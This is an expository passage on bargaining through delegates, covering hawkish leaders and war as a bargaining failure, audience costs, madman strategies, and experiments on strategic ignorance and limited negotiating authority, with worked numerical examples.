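Delegates can make a low offer easier to accept and still make bargaining less efficient. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) tried to explain why people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always find the available gains, while negotiations elsewhere often break down. It proposed that the difference arises because agents usually conduct real negotiations. When Schotter and colleagues had agents bargain in place of the principals, inefficiency rose substantially.

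This fits the painting example, where two principals can each choose a sensible delegate and still lose a sale that would have benefited both. Delegates have less opportunity to cause such failures in the ultimatum game, because one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse it. The experiment does not show that agents cause most breakdowns outside the laboratory, where the parties may also know less about each other's position and have more at stake.

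## Hawkish leaders and tied hands in international crises

War takes lives and money from both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. A country can try to get better terms by choosing a hawkish leader, one who minds the losses of war less, or values the stakes more, than its citizens do.

### War as a failure of bargaining

Political scientists often describe a crisis as a negotiation over a prize, such as a disputed territory, worth 1. Suppose states A and B would each win a war with probability 0.5, and the winner would take the whole prize. Fighting would also reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from war, so both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is called the bargaining range. If they agree on the midpoint, each gets 0.5.

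If A's citizens choose a leader who feels a cost of only 0.05, he would rather fight than accept less than 0.45, so the range becomes 0.45 to 0.7 and the midpoint rises to 0.575. A leader who felt the full cost but valued the prize four times as highly as the citizens do would reach the same bargain.

| Cost felt by A's leader | Cost felt by B's leader | Acceptable shares for A | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
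| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.575 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 only | 0.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | None | War |

If both countries choose hawks, the advantage cancels out and the range shrinks. Its width is the sum of the costs that the two leaders feel, so it disappears only if that sum is negative. At least one leader must then gain from the fighting itself, perhaps in power or glory. If B has an ordinary leader, A's citizens would do best with such a leader, since one with a felt cost of −0.2 would get them 0.7. But if B's citizens had chosen a hawk too, war would follow and leave both countries with 0.3.

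A narrow range is dangerous because leaders may disagree about who would win. Governments keep some of their military strength secret, so both leaders may have reason to be optimistic. Suppose each thinks his own side has a 0.6 chance of winning. If both feel a cost of 0.2 from war, A's leader wants at least 0.4 and B's will concede up to 0.6, so they can still settle. If both feel a cost of only 0.05, A's leader wants at least 0.55 and B's will concede at most 0.45, so they can't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each wants to seem stronger than he is, so neither can trust what the other says.

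Hawks also take more risks when they are unsure how hawkish the other side is. Suppose A's leader is equally likely to feel a cost of 0.2 or 0.05 from war, and B's leader, who cannot tell which, makes a single final offer. A's leader will always accept 0.45, leaving B with 0.55. He will accept 0.3, leaving B with 0.7, only if he feels the higher cost; otherwise he will fight. If B's leader feels a cost of 0.2, offering 0.3 is worth an average of (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 to him, so he offers 0.45 instead. If he feels a cost of 0.05, offering 0.3 is worth (0.7 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575, so he risks war. B's citizens bear the full cost of war and get an average of 0.5 from that offer instead of a certain 0.55, so here choosing a hawk leaves them worse off.

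### When citizens want a biased leader

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, asked when citizens would choose a leader more inclined to war than they are. In their model, a leader controls a share *a* of his country's wealth and would receive a share *a*′ of anything it won in a war. His bias is *B* = *a*′/*a*, so a general who holds 1% of the country's wealth but would take 3% of the spoils has a bias of 3. The bias can also stand for power or prestige, and it is below 1 for a politician who fears losing office after a defeat.

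A war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. If country 1 has wealth *w*₁ and wins with probability *p*, its leader prefers war to peace without any payment if

*B* × *pGw*₂ > (*C* + (1 − *p*)*G*) × *w*₁.

The left side is the leader's expected gain multiplied by his bias, and the right side is his expected loss. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning, *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4. The condition is then 20*B* > 30, so a leader wants war if his bias is above 1.5.

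An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, because his country would lose 10 on average by fighting. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the expected gain of 20 as 60, which exceeds the expected loss by 30. He will keep the peace for a payment of 10, because he counts that as 30 too. The table shows what ordinary citizens can expect if the threatened country pays the smallest amount that will prevent a war.

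| Bias of leaders 1 and 2 | Result | Country 1's wealth | Country 2's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Peace | 100 | 100 |
| 2 and 1 | Country 2 pays 5 | 105 | 95 |
| 3 and 1 | Country 2 pays 10 | 110 | 90 |
| 2 and 2, or 3 and 3 | War | 90 on average | 90 on average |

Jackson and Morelli compare this to the Hawk–Dove game, in which each side wants to be aggressive if the other will give way. If country 1's leader has a bias of 2, country 2's citizens are better off with an unbiased leader who pays 5 than with a hawkish leader of their own. At a bias of 3, the payment is as bad for them as the war, so country 1 cannot gain by choosing a leader with a bias above 3.

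Two unbiased leaders never fight in this model if they can make payments and binding treaties. Jackson and Morelli propose this as an explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. The explanation assumes that democratic leaders share their citizens' interests. But when citizens choose their leaders in the model, every peaceful equilibrium has at least one country whose leader has a bias above 1. Hawks are attractive to citizens because payments are possible. Without payments, a leader decides only whether to fight, and citizens want someone who would decide as they would.

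War also occurs in equilibria where each country chooses an extreme hawk because it expects the other to. Jackson and Morelli find these less plausible, but show that war can also follow from a reasonable gamble. Suppose the winner of a war would take 40% of the loser's wealth with probability 0.9 and 60% with probability 0.1, and country 1 must choose its leader before anyone knows which. A leader with a bias of 2 would get a payment of 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, an average of 5.5. A leader with a bias of 3 would get 10 in the first case, but would demand about 16.7 in the second, which country 2 would refuse, leading to war. The war would cost country 1 an average of 10, so its average gain with this leader is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Its citizens therefore choose the more extreme hawk and accept a one in ten chance of war.

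Payments may not prevent war if nothing stops the recipient from attacking afterwards. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 satisfies an aggressive neighbour, but a payment of 10 raises his chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, and he attacks. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a long-serving leader. A country that can select such a leader always picks one biased towards war, and the war sometimes starts only after a long delay.

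### Tying hands and sinking costs

A country with an ordinary leader can still commit itself if he ensures that he will be worse off for backing down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, or sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops.

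Suppose A's leader takes all the harm of a war into account, so he would normally accept any share above 0.3. He promises on television to fight unless A gets 0.6, and breaking this promise would lose him political support worth 0.3 to him. Accepting 0.5 would now be worth only 0.2, so he would rather fight, which is worth 0.3. B's leader would rather concede 0.6 than fight, so he gives way if he understands A's position. The promise has turned an ordinary leader into a hawk for the length of the crisis. If B's leader has made the same promise to his own public, the two countries will fight a war that neither leader wanted.

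Sunk costs work differently because the money is gone whether the leader fights or settles, so spending it does not change the smallest share he will accept. It can only reveal how much he values the prize. Suppose B's leader cannot tell whether his opponent is an ordinary leader, who values the prize at 1 as A's citizens do, or a hawk, who values it at 4. Under the midpoint rule, A gets 0.5 in the first case and 0.575 in the second. The extra 0.075 is worth 0.075 to the ordinary leader and 0.3 to the hawk. If mobilising costs 0.1, only the hawk will do it, so B's leader can believe the signal. But A's citizens value the prize as the ordinary leader does, so they pay 0.1 for a gain worth 0.075 to them. In this example, any signal expensive enough to deter an ordinary leader costs the citizens more than they gain from it.

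Leaders who tie their hands incur no cost from doing so if the other side gives way. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders do not bluff in equilibrium in either version of his model. Actual mobilisations usually combine the two, because they sink costs and also put troops at the border, which lowers the cost of fighting. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of signal, one with costs that the sender pays in instalments and one with costs that he can later reduce. In his experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only signals with reducible costs could do so when they were low.

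### Constraints at home

Other people's powers may also tie a leader's hands. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels, in which leaders bargain with each other and then must get the result accepted at home. The legislature plays the same part as the board in Schelling's house sale. If A's legislature will reject any treaty that gives A less than 0.55, B has to concede at least that much to get a treaty, even though A's leader would have settled for 0.3. But if B's legislature insists on at least 0.5 for B, no treaty can pass.

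The threat of losing office can help a soft negotiator as well. Clare (2013), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argued that a dove has more leverage when the opposition at home is hawkish. The foreign government would rather deal with the dove in future, so it offers more now to keep him in power. Citizens may then benefit from having a hawk in opposition without the risks of putting him in office.

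### The evidence on audience costs

The political price of making a threat and then backing down is known as an audience cost. In an influential article of 1994, Fearon argued that these costs give democracies an advantage, because voters can punish a leader who bluffs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this mechanism in the history of crises after 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. They gave four reasons:

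- Leaders prefer to keep their options open, so they make vague threats. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a leader who had not been committed before.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- Voters who care about national honour object to weakness whether or not the leader has made a threat.
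- Authoritarian governments do not pay much attention to how a democratic leader's voters would react.

Snyder and Borghard chose cases that should have suited the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the democratic side backed down and the public did not punish its leader. In the Iran hostage crisis, the public did punish the president, but Snyder and Borghard generally found such punishment only where voters were already hawkish. They interpreted the 1898 Fashoda crisis between Britain and France the same way. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, appeared to tie his hands by publishing his diplomatic correspondence, but the public and part of his cabinet had already demanded a hard line. Voters who want a hard line for its own sake constrain their leader, but he hasn't created that constraint to gain an advantage.

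Survey experiments give the theory more support. Snyder and Borghard describe an experiment Michael Tomz published in 2007, in which respondents disapproved of hypothetical leaders who failed to carry out a threat, even after he accounted for their views on the policy. Snyder and Borghard doubt that the result carries over to real crises, because the survey drew attention to the unfulfilled threat and news coverage may not. A later experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs were much smaller when the president cited new information that justified backing down.

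Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so audience costs could matter even if no leader ever incurred them. This makes the absence of punishment weak evidence against the theory. The last of Snyder and Borghard's four reasons is harder to explain away, because a promise on television gives a leader no leverage over a rival who does not know or believe that breaking it would hurt the leader.

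### Hawks as peacemakers

A leader who has little aversion to war may nevertheless be better placed to end a rivalry. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Voters know less than their leader about whether a rival can be trusted, so they judge the leader's peace proposal partly by his reputation.

For example, suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that conditions favour peace. A dove would propose peace 95% of the time if conditions were good and 70% of the time if they were bad. A hawk would propose it 80% of the time if conditions were good and 10% of the time if they were bad. Voters should then put the chance of good conditions at 58% if a dove proposes peace and 89% if a hawk does.

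Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments. They told American respondents about a hawkish or dovish president who either made a conciliatory gesture towards China or kept to the existing policy. According to their account in Good Authority, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. Respondents had more confidence in a hawk's overture and were more likely to see him as a moderate for making it.

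Politicians may also have an electoral motive. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled two states that learn over two periods whether they can cooperate. He noted that pursuing diplomacy moves a hawkish party towards the political centre, which may win it votes. Doves lack this incentive and may even act tough to avoid looking weak.

For this reason, a foreign government might prefer to negotiate with a hawk, even though he demands more. In the crisis example, suppose a dove's agreement would give A 0.5 and a hawk's would give A 0.575. Suppose also that A's public would approve the dove's agreement half of the time and the hawk's 90% of the time. If a rejected agreement means war, B's expected payoff is 0.4 with the dove and about 0.41 with the hawk. A's citizens gain much more from having the hawk negotiate, as their expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.55.

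The argument depends on voters being able to reject the agreement or remove the leader. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) therefore expects hawks to be the better peacemakers in democracies and doves in autocracies, where leaders have less need to persuade the public. He compares the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev with the peace between Israel and Egypt under Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. In both cases, a democratic hawk reached an agreement with an autocratic dove. Sadat thought Begin's reputation would help persuade Israelis to give up land, and 75% of the Israeli public supported the Camp David accords shortly before parliament voted on them. Sadat carried on even when several of his foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned.

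These cases fit Goldfien's theory, but both are successes with the same pairing of leaders, so they cannot show that other pairings do worse. Goldfien accepts that someone still needs to examine the full set of international rivalries.

### Which leaders start and end wars

In *Leader Hawkishness, Political Survival, and Interstate Crises*, Carter (2024) found that among leaders from 1919 to 2001, hawks were more likely than doves to start a crisis. The difference was greatest when leaders were politically secure. When circumstances such as a territorial dispute made a country likely to start a crisis, doves were more likely than hawks to lose power, and new leaders tended to be more hawkish than those they replaced.

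This is roughly what we would expect from Jackson and Morelli's model, since a hawk is only useful against a rival. But voters who feel threatened may choose hawks because they associate them with strength, without thinking about how the other side will respond. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to test whether rivals offer hawks better terms, and Carter's does not.

Hawkishness is also difficult to measure without looking at whether a leader went to war, which would make the argument circular. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, instead estimated it from leaders' backgrounds, political orientations and psychological traits. Miller (2026), in *Looks that kill*, used the facial width-to-height ratio of leaders from 1947 to 2010. This ratio is available for most leaders, but its connection with aggression is too uncertain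 for it to be strong evidence of hawkishness.

A leader's combat experience is easier to establish. Tappe Ortiz (2025), in *Dovish Hawks*, found that civil wars were more likely to end in peace agreements if the head of the government had fought in combat. She attributes this to such leaders being more sensitive to loss of life and having a hawkish reputation, which wins them support at home and makes rebels take them seriously. If she is right, they differ from the hawks in the bargaining model, who mind war less. A leader who dreads war but has a fierce reputation could get the hawk's better terms with less risk of fighting, as long as nobody tests his willingness to fight.

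## Madman strategies

The hawks in the bargaining model have different goals but calculate as carefully as anyone else. A leader might also gain an advantage by seeming not to calculate. The madman theory holds that a leader does better in a crisis if opponents think he is mad. The term "madman" is used both for leaders with extreme but consistent goals and for leaders whose choices are hard to predict, although opponents have reason to treat the two kinds differently.

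### From Ellsberg's lecture to Nixon's bombers

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise to pretend to be mad. The idea became more important with nuclear weapons, because a sane leader has little reason to carry out a threat that would also destroy his own country. Schelling thought such threats were hardest to make credible when they were meant to make an opponent give something up. According to H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, carrying out that kind of threat means being the first to use nuclear weapons.

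The American strategist Daniel Ellsberg set out the madman theory in "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture he gave in Boston in March 1959. As *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) describes his argument, a blackmailer who threatens a war that would do great harm to both sides is more likely to get what he demands from another state if he is "convincingly mad". He can seem unpredictable, so that his victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be entirely predictable but have unusual goals, such as not minding war or refusing anything short of total victory. Ellsberg thought that Hitler had relied on seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland, and on seeming to have abnormal goals when he demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia.

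Schelling also argued that irrationality could be useful in a conflict, but he did not separate the two kinds of irrationality. Neither he nor Ellsberg was necessarily recommending the strategy. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave. History News Network found no civilian strategist of the late 1950s who advocated it. According to *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015), Henry Kissinger later did, and he oversaw much of its use while working for President Nixon.

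The name comes from Nixon, whose chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled him explaining the "Madman Theory" during the Vietnam War. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He predicted that Ho Chi Minh would beg for peace within two days.

In October 1969, Nixon ordered a secret operation called Giant Lance, in which 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers flew towards the Soviet Union. Acharya and Grillo, citing a history by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, say that he wanted the Soviets to think he might be mad enough to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where the war continued for years. According to McManus's review of their research, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed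 to persuade their opponents that they would carry out their nuclear threats.

### Why sane leaders imitate crazy ones

An opponent doesn't have to be sure that a leader is crazy. Suppose a challenger gains 1 if the leader backs down and loses 9 if he fights, and that only a crazy leader would fight. If the chance that he is crazy is *q*, pressing him is worth

(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 1 − 10*q*.

The challenger therefore presses unless *q* exceeds 0.1.

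A sane leader who expects a second challenger may fight the first one to look crazy. Suppose fighting leaves him 1 worse off than backing down, keeping the second challenger away is worth 2 to him, and any given leader has a 0.5% chance of being crazy. If sane leaders never fought, the second challenger would assume that any leader who fought was crazy and stay away, so a sane leader would gain by fighting. If sane leaders always fought, the second challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would challenge the leader anyway.

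In equilibrium, sane leaders fight the first challenger about 4.5% of the time. This makes the total chance of a fight 5%, and a leader who has fought has a 10% chance of being crazy. At that probability, the second challenger is indifferent between pressing and staying away. It stays away half of the time, which is just enough to make fighting worthwhile for a sane leader. The first challenger still presses, because a 5% risk of a fight is below its threshold.

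If the initial chance of craziness were above 1%, the same reasoning would put the total chance of a fight above 10%, and the first challenger would stay away too. The prospect of one more dispute therefore lowers the initial chance of craziness needed to deter the first challenger from 10% to 1%.

Acharya and Grillo show how imitation can cause a war. In their introductory example, country A can attack country B or keep the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or start a total war. The payoffs below are for a case in which A is relatively strong.

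| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks and B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| B retaliates and A accepts an armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| B retaliates and A starts a total war | 0 | 0 |

If B knows that A's leader is sane, there is no war, because B would retaliate against an attack, A would then accept an armistice, and A prefers peace to that outcome. But there might be a 1% chance that A's leader is crazy, meaning that he always attacks and chooses total war. If only crazy leaders attacked, B would surrender to any attack, so a sane leader would want to attack too.

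In equilibrium, a sane leader attacks about 10% of the time and B retaliates against about 91% of attacks. The chance of war is 10%, ten times the chance that A's leader is crazy. Both leaders are sane in more than nine out of ten of these wars.

The sane leader gains from pretending to be crazy only if B thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that he is. B then surrenders to every attack, and A gets 3 instead of 2. At lower probabilities, B retaliates so often that attacking gives A an average of 2, the same as peace.

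In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either leader may be crazy. If both are unlikely to be crazy, sane leaders on both sides sometimes pretend to be, but neither profits from it. Each would do better if he could commit to pretending less often. If one leader is very likely to be crazy, the other may not pretend at all, since a crazy opponent will not give way.

### Threats and assurances

In the example, the fighting stops when B surrenders, even if A's leader is crazy. A real opponent may doubt that a crazy leader would stop. As Schelling pointed out, a threat to shoot someone if he takes another step works only if he believes he will be safe if he stops.

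Suppose an opponent would lose 1 unit of utility by giving in to a demand and 10 by being attacked. It should give in only if doing so reduces the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points. The table uses invented probabilities for an ordinary leader and for the four kinds of madness that McManus distinguishes.

| How the leader seems | Chance of attack if the opponent refuses | Chance if it gives in | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of giving in | Opponent's choice |
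|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |
| Extreme about this issue only | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 | Give in |
| Impulsive when provoked | 30% | 0% | 3 | 1 | Give in |
| Extreme about everything | 100% | 95% | 10 | 10.5 | Refuse |
| Impulsive at any time | 30% | 25% | 3 | 3.5 | Refuse |

McManus expects a leader to do best if he seems extreme about a single issue, because he is almost certain to carry out his threat and the opponent can give in without expecting further demands. A leader who loses his temper only when provoked can also gain, but less reliably. If conceding lowered the opponent's payoff by 4 instead of 1, the opponent would refuse the hot-tempered leader and accept a 30% risk of attack, but would still give in to the leader who was sure to fight.

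The other two kinds of madness are likely to harm a leader. If he is never satisfied, each concession leads to another demand, so the opponent may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger. If he attacks on a whim, giving in does little to protect the opponent. Andrew Kydd and McManus reach a similar conclusion in a formal model of leaders who do not mind war. When a state can attack even after getting what it demanded, having less to lose from war can make it harder for that state to win concessions peacefully. Jackson and Morelli's aggressive neighbour, who attacked after a payment had made him stronger, presents the same problem.

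McManus illustrates each kind with a leader whose opponents thought him mad in that way:

- Hitler seemed extreme about one issue during the Sudetenland crisis of 1938.
- Khrushchev seemed impulsive when provoked during the Berlin crisis.
- Saddam Hussein seemed extreme about everything in his confrontation with the George W. Bush administration.
- Muammar al-Qaddafi seemed impulsive at any time in his confrontation with the Reagan administration.

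Hitler's case shows how much a madman strategy depends on a believable promise to stop once demands are met. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad" early in September 1938, but after meeting him told the cabinet that he showed "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler's goals were extreme but believed, or at least hoped, that they were limited to uniting Germans. Britain and France let him have the Sudetenland. In March 1939 he occupied the rest of the Czech lands, where few Germans lived, and Britain then promised to defend Poland.

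The four cases cannot prove the theory. McManus had few well-documented crises to choose from, and she accepts that other factors, such as the opponents' determination, also affected the results. But her argument gives a principal a reason to prefer a delegate who is fanatical about the issue in dispute and reasonable about everything else over one with a general reputation for wildness. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was both obsessed with communism and unable to control his temper, so it was unclear which kind of madman they were supposed to fear.

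### Do leaders who seem mad get their way?

*Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus 2021), a larger statistical study, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. It tested whether other countries were more likely the following year to start a military dispute with a leader who had this reputation, and whether countries were more likely to fight back when such a leader started one. The table converts the study's estimates into approximate probabilities, starting from the average rates in its data.

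| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance that a given country starts a dispute with him in a year | Chance that his target fights back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% |
| Strong | 6% | 59% |

A strong reputation for madness appears to hurt a leader in both situations. A slight one makes a leader somewhat more likely to become a target. The drop from 42% to 35% in the last column is not statistically significant.

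The result for targets that fight back is fragile. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes in that part of the study, and the effect disappears if reputation is averaged over five or ten years. The first result holds up better in McManus's alternative tests, but Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most. Leaders may also acquire this reputation through behaviour that would provoke other countries anyway. McManus partly controls for this by accounting for disputes the leaders had recently started.

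McManus also found that a slight reputation for madness helped leaders who started disputes if their country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power. A strong reputation did more harm the more powerful the country was. Both findings come from a correction she published after discovering an error in her data on military power. They fit her explanation, since a weak country is less able to exploit a concession by attacking later. Her results on who becomes a target do not fit it, because a reputation for madness did more harm to weaker countries in those results.

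Other research is more favourable to the theory. McManus cites psychological experiments in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or changeable emotions. She also cites Seanon Wong's work on the Berlin crisis, which suggests that anger can influence opponents when a usually calm leader shows it. Such a leader would seem mad only in particular circumstances, which is the kind of madness McManus expects to help.

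### The cost at home

A leader who persuades foreign opponents that he is mad may also alarm his own voters. *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but did him significant harm at home. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the theory than most earlier research provides, although the domestic harm may cancel the gains abroad. As with the experiments on audience costs, survey answers may not match how governments and voters behave in a real crisis.

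Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, suggests that the domestic downsides of seeming mad were a key reason Nixon hid his madman strategy from the American public. He needed Moscow and Hanoi, but not his voters, to see him as mad. The magazine applies the same argument to President Trump's trade war, in which he asks the public to accept higher prices now in return for a promise of more domestic production later.

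Trump has been much more open than Nixon. He said in 2016 that the United States needed to be unpredictable, and in 2019 he claimed that an approach others had called crazy had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) notes that some people call him a madman because he has repeatedly claimed that peace with Iran was near and then continued military action. It suggests, more sympathetically, that he may be a sane leader feigning irrationality to get better terms, doing "openly and regularly" what Nixon did selectively and in secret.

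McManus (2025), in a seminar also called *Crazy Like a Fox*, was more doubtful about the strategy in general. She argued that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit to peace, especially when the reputation is very strong. If Iran's leaders expect attacks to continue whatever they agree to, they have less reason to make concessions, even if they take every threat seriously. The strategy could still work if they think the attacks are a response to their refusals. A leader who says he is being unpredictable on purpose creates a separate problem, because he gives his opponents a reason to think he is calculating.

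## Delegates who know less or can do less

Tough negotiators, hawks and leaders who seem mad all have, or appear to have, different goals from their principals. A delegate with exactly the same goals as the principal can also change a rival's behaviour if the delegate lacks information, authority, accurate beliefs or the ability to plan a clever reply.

### Out of reach

Schelling argued that a threat works only if it reaches the person who has to give way. Suppose a blackmailer demands 50 from a company by noon and will otherwise publish its secrets, which would cost the company 100 and the blackmailer 10. If the owner gets the message and believes it, she will pay. But if she has left a manager in charge and nobody can contact him before the evening, the threat cannot produce a payment. Carrying it out would cost the blackmailer 10 and gain him nothing, so he has no reason to make it. This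 protects the company only if the blackmailer knows the manager cannot be reached. If he thinks the manager has read the message, he may wait until noon and publish, and the company loses 100 instead of 50.

Not knowing the other side's position can help in a similar way. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, compare it to two people about to collide on a busy street, where the one who notices steps aside for the one looking at the ground. A delegate who doesn't know how much his terms will hurt the other side cannot soften them in response, so the other side has to accept them or lose the deal.

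Some kinds of ignorance only make a negotiator easier to exploit. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe a 1982 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which people made lower offers to opponents who did not know how much money there was to share. In the sale of the painting, a seller's envoy who does not know that the buyer values it at 100 might accept 50 and think he has done well.

### Ignorance in the laboratory

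Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people would choose ignorance when it gave them an advantage. Player A demanded a share of 100 points, then player B did the same, and both got nothing if the demands totaled more than 100. If B sees A's demand first, A can ask for 99 and leave B to choose between 1 and nothing. If A knows that B won't see it, each has to guess what the other will demand. Many divisions are then possible equilibria, but Poulsen and Roos expected players to settle on an even split.

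B should therefore refuse to look, but only if A knows she has refused. If A cannot tell, his demand will be the same whether or not she looks, so she does better to look and take what is left.

In the experiment, 254 subjects at the University of Copenhagen played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners. The table gives the results for the three versions in which B could choose.

| When B chose whether to look | B players who refused | B's average points if she refused | B's average points if she looked |
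|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's demand, and A saw her choice | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Before A's demand, but A did not see her choice | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| After A's demand | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |

When A could see whether B had chosen to stay ignorant, fewer than 40% of B players did so in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end. In the other two versions, most made the right choice from the start. Poulsen and Roos suggest that the value of commitment may be easier to learn in simple bargaining than in a quantity market, where players also have to work out how output affects profit.

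A earned about the same on average whether B visibly refused to look at his demand (46.1 points) or looked at it (45.9), even though he demanded about 50 points instead of 63 when she refused. B players who saw a greedy demand often asked for more than was left, which gave both players nothing, whereas those who had not seen the demand could not react to it in anger. In a further version where B always saw the demand, about 22% of B players asked for too much when A demanded 65, and about 70% did when he demanded 80.

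In Conrads and Irlenbusch's experiment, 592 participants in Cologne each played an ultimatum game once. The proposer offered either option A, which paid him €6, or option B, which paid him €4. The responder's payoffs depended on chance. In one case, A paid her €5 and B paid her €1, so both players preferred A. In the other, these amounts were swapped, so their interests conflicted. The responder always knew which case applied. If she rejected the offer, both got nothing.

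The table covers four of the experiment's five versions, and only the case where the players' interests conflicted. In the first two, the experimenters decided whether the proposer knew about the conflict. In the third and fourth, he could choose to find out, but in the fourth, attempts to find out failed half the time. Responders in that version could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried.

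| What the proposer knew | Proposers who offered A | Responders willing to accept A |
|---|---|---|
| Informed by the experimenters | 56% | 69% |
| Kept ignorant by the experimenters | 94% | 94% |
| Chose to find out | 9% | 40% |
| Chose not to find out | 100% | 58% |
| Tried to find out and succeeded | 15% | 40% |
| Ignorant, and may have tried to find out | 90% | 68% |

When the experimenters kept proposers ignorant, responders accepted almost every offer, and proposers' average earnings over both cases rose from €5.19 to €5.69. Choosing ignorance was less effective. The difference between 58% and 40% could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the difference between 68% and 40% is modest. These percentages come from groups of 12 to 35 people. In the fifth version, responders never learned whether the proposer had found out. In that version, 88% of proposers chose to find out, compared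 with 76% in the third and fourth, and half of the responders were willing to accept A.

In the version where attempts to find out could fail, ignorant proposers earned €5.20 on average and informed ones €4.83, from which Conrads and Irlenbusch concluded that strategic ignorance can pay. But informed proposers earned less partly because most of them offered the fairer option. An informed proposer who cared only about money could have offered A when both players preferred it and B when their interests conflicted, and B would have guaranteed him €4. A proposer who does not know whether their interests conflict offers A. If they do conflict, he earns 6*r* on average, where *r* is the chance that the responder accepts, so ignorance pays only if *r* is above 2/3. Responders accepted much more often than that when the proposer had no choice about knowing, slightly more often when his intentions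 were unclear, and less often when he had clearly chosen not to know.

Although the players in both experiments acted for themselves, the results suggest that a principal who wants to benefit from ignorance should send someone who could not have known the facts, rather than someone who could have asked but didn't.

### No power to concede

An envoy may understand the other side's position perfectly and still lack the authority to concede, like the buyer in Schelling's house sale whose board had authorised only $16,000. Suppose two companies are dividing 100, and envoys with full authority would agree on 50 each. If one company's envoy is not allowed to accept less than 70, and nobody can change his instructions before the deadline, the other company does best to give him 70 and keep 30.

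The disadvantage appears when the talks turn up a better idea. Suppose the envoys sometimes discover that their companies could share a patent instead, which would be worth 90 to each. An envoy with full authority would agree to this. One whose instructions allow only cash has to turn it down and take the 70. If such an opportunity arises with probability *s*, an envoy with full authority gets

50(1 − *s*) + 90*s* = 50 + 40*s*

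on average. This is more than 70 if *s* is above 1/2. If the other company has no cash to offer when the patent deal comes up, the restricted envoy gets nothing in those cases, and full authority is better whenever *s* is above about 18%. A negotiator with tough tastes would not have this problem, because he could see that 90 was better than 70.

The company could let its envoy call home if something new came up. But the other side would then describe any request for a concession as something new and ask him to make the call. Limited authority therefore suits talks about a single figure, such as a price, better than talks in which the two sides are still finding out what they could offer each other.

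### Overconfident traders and managers

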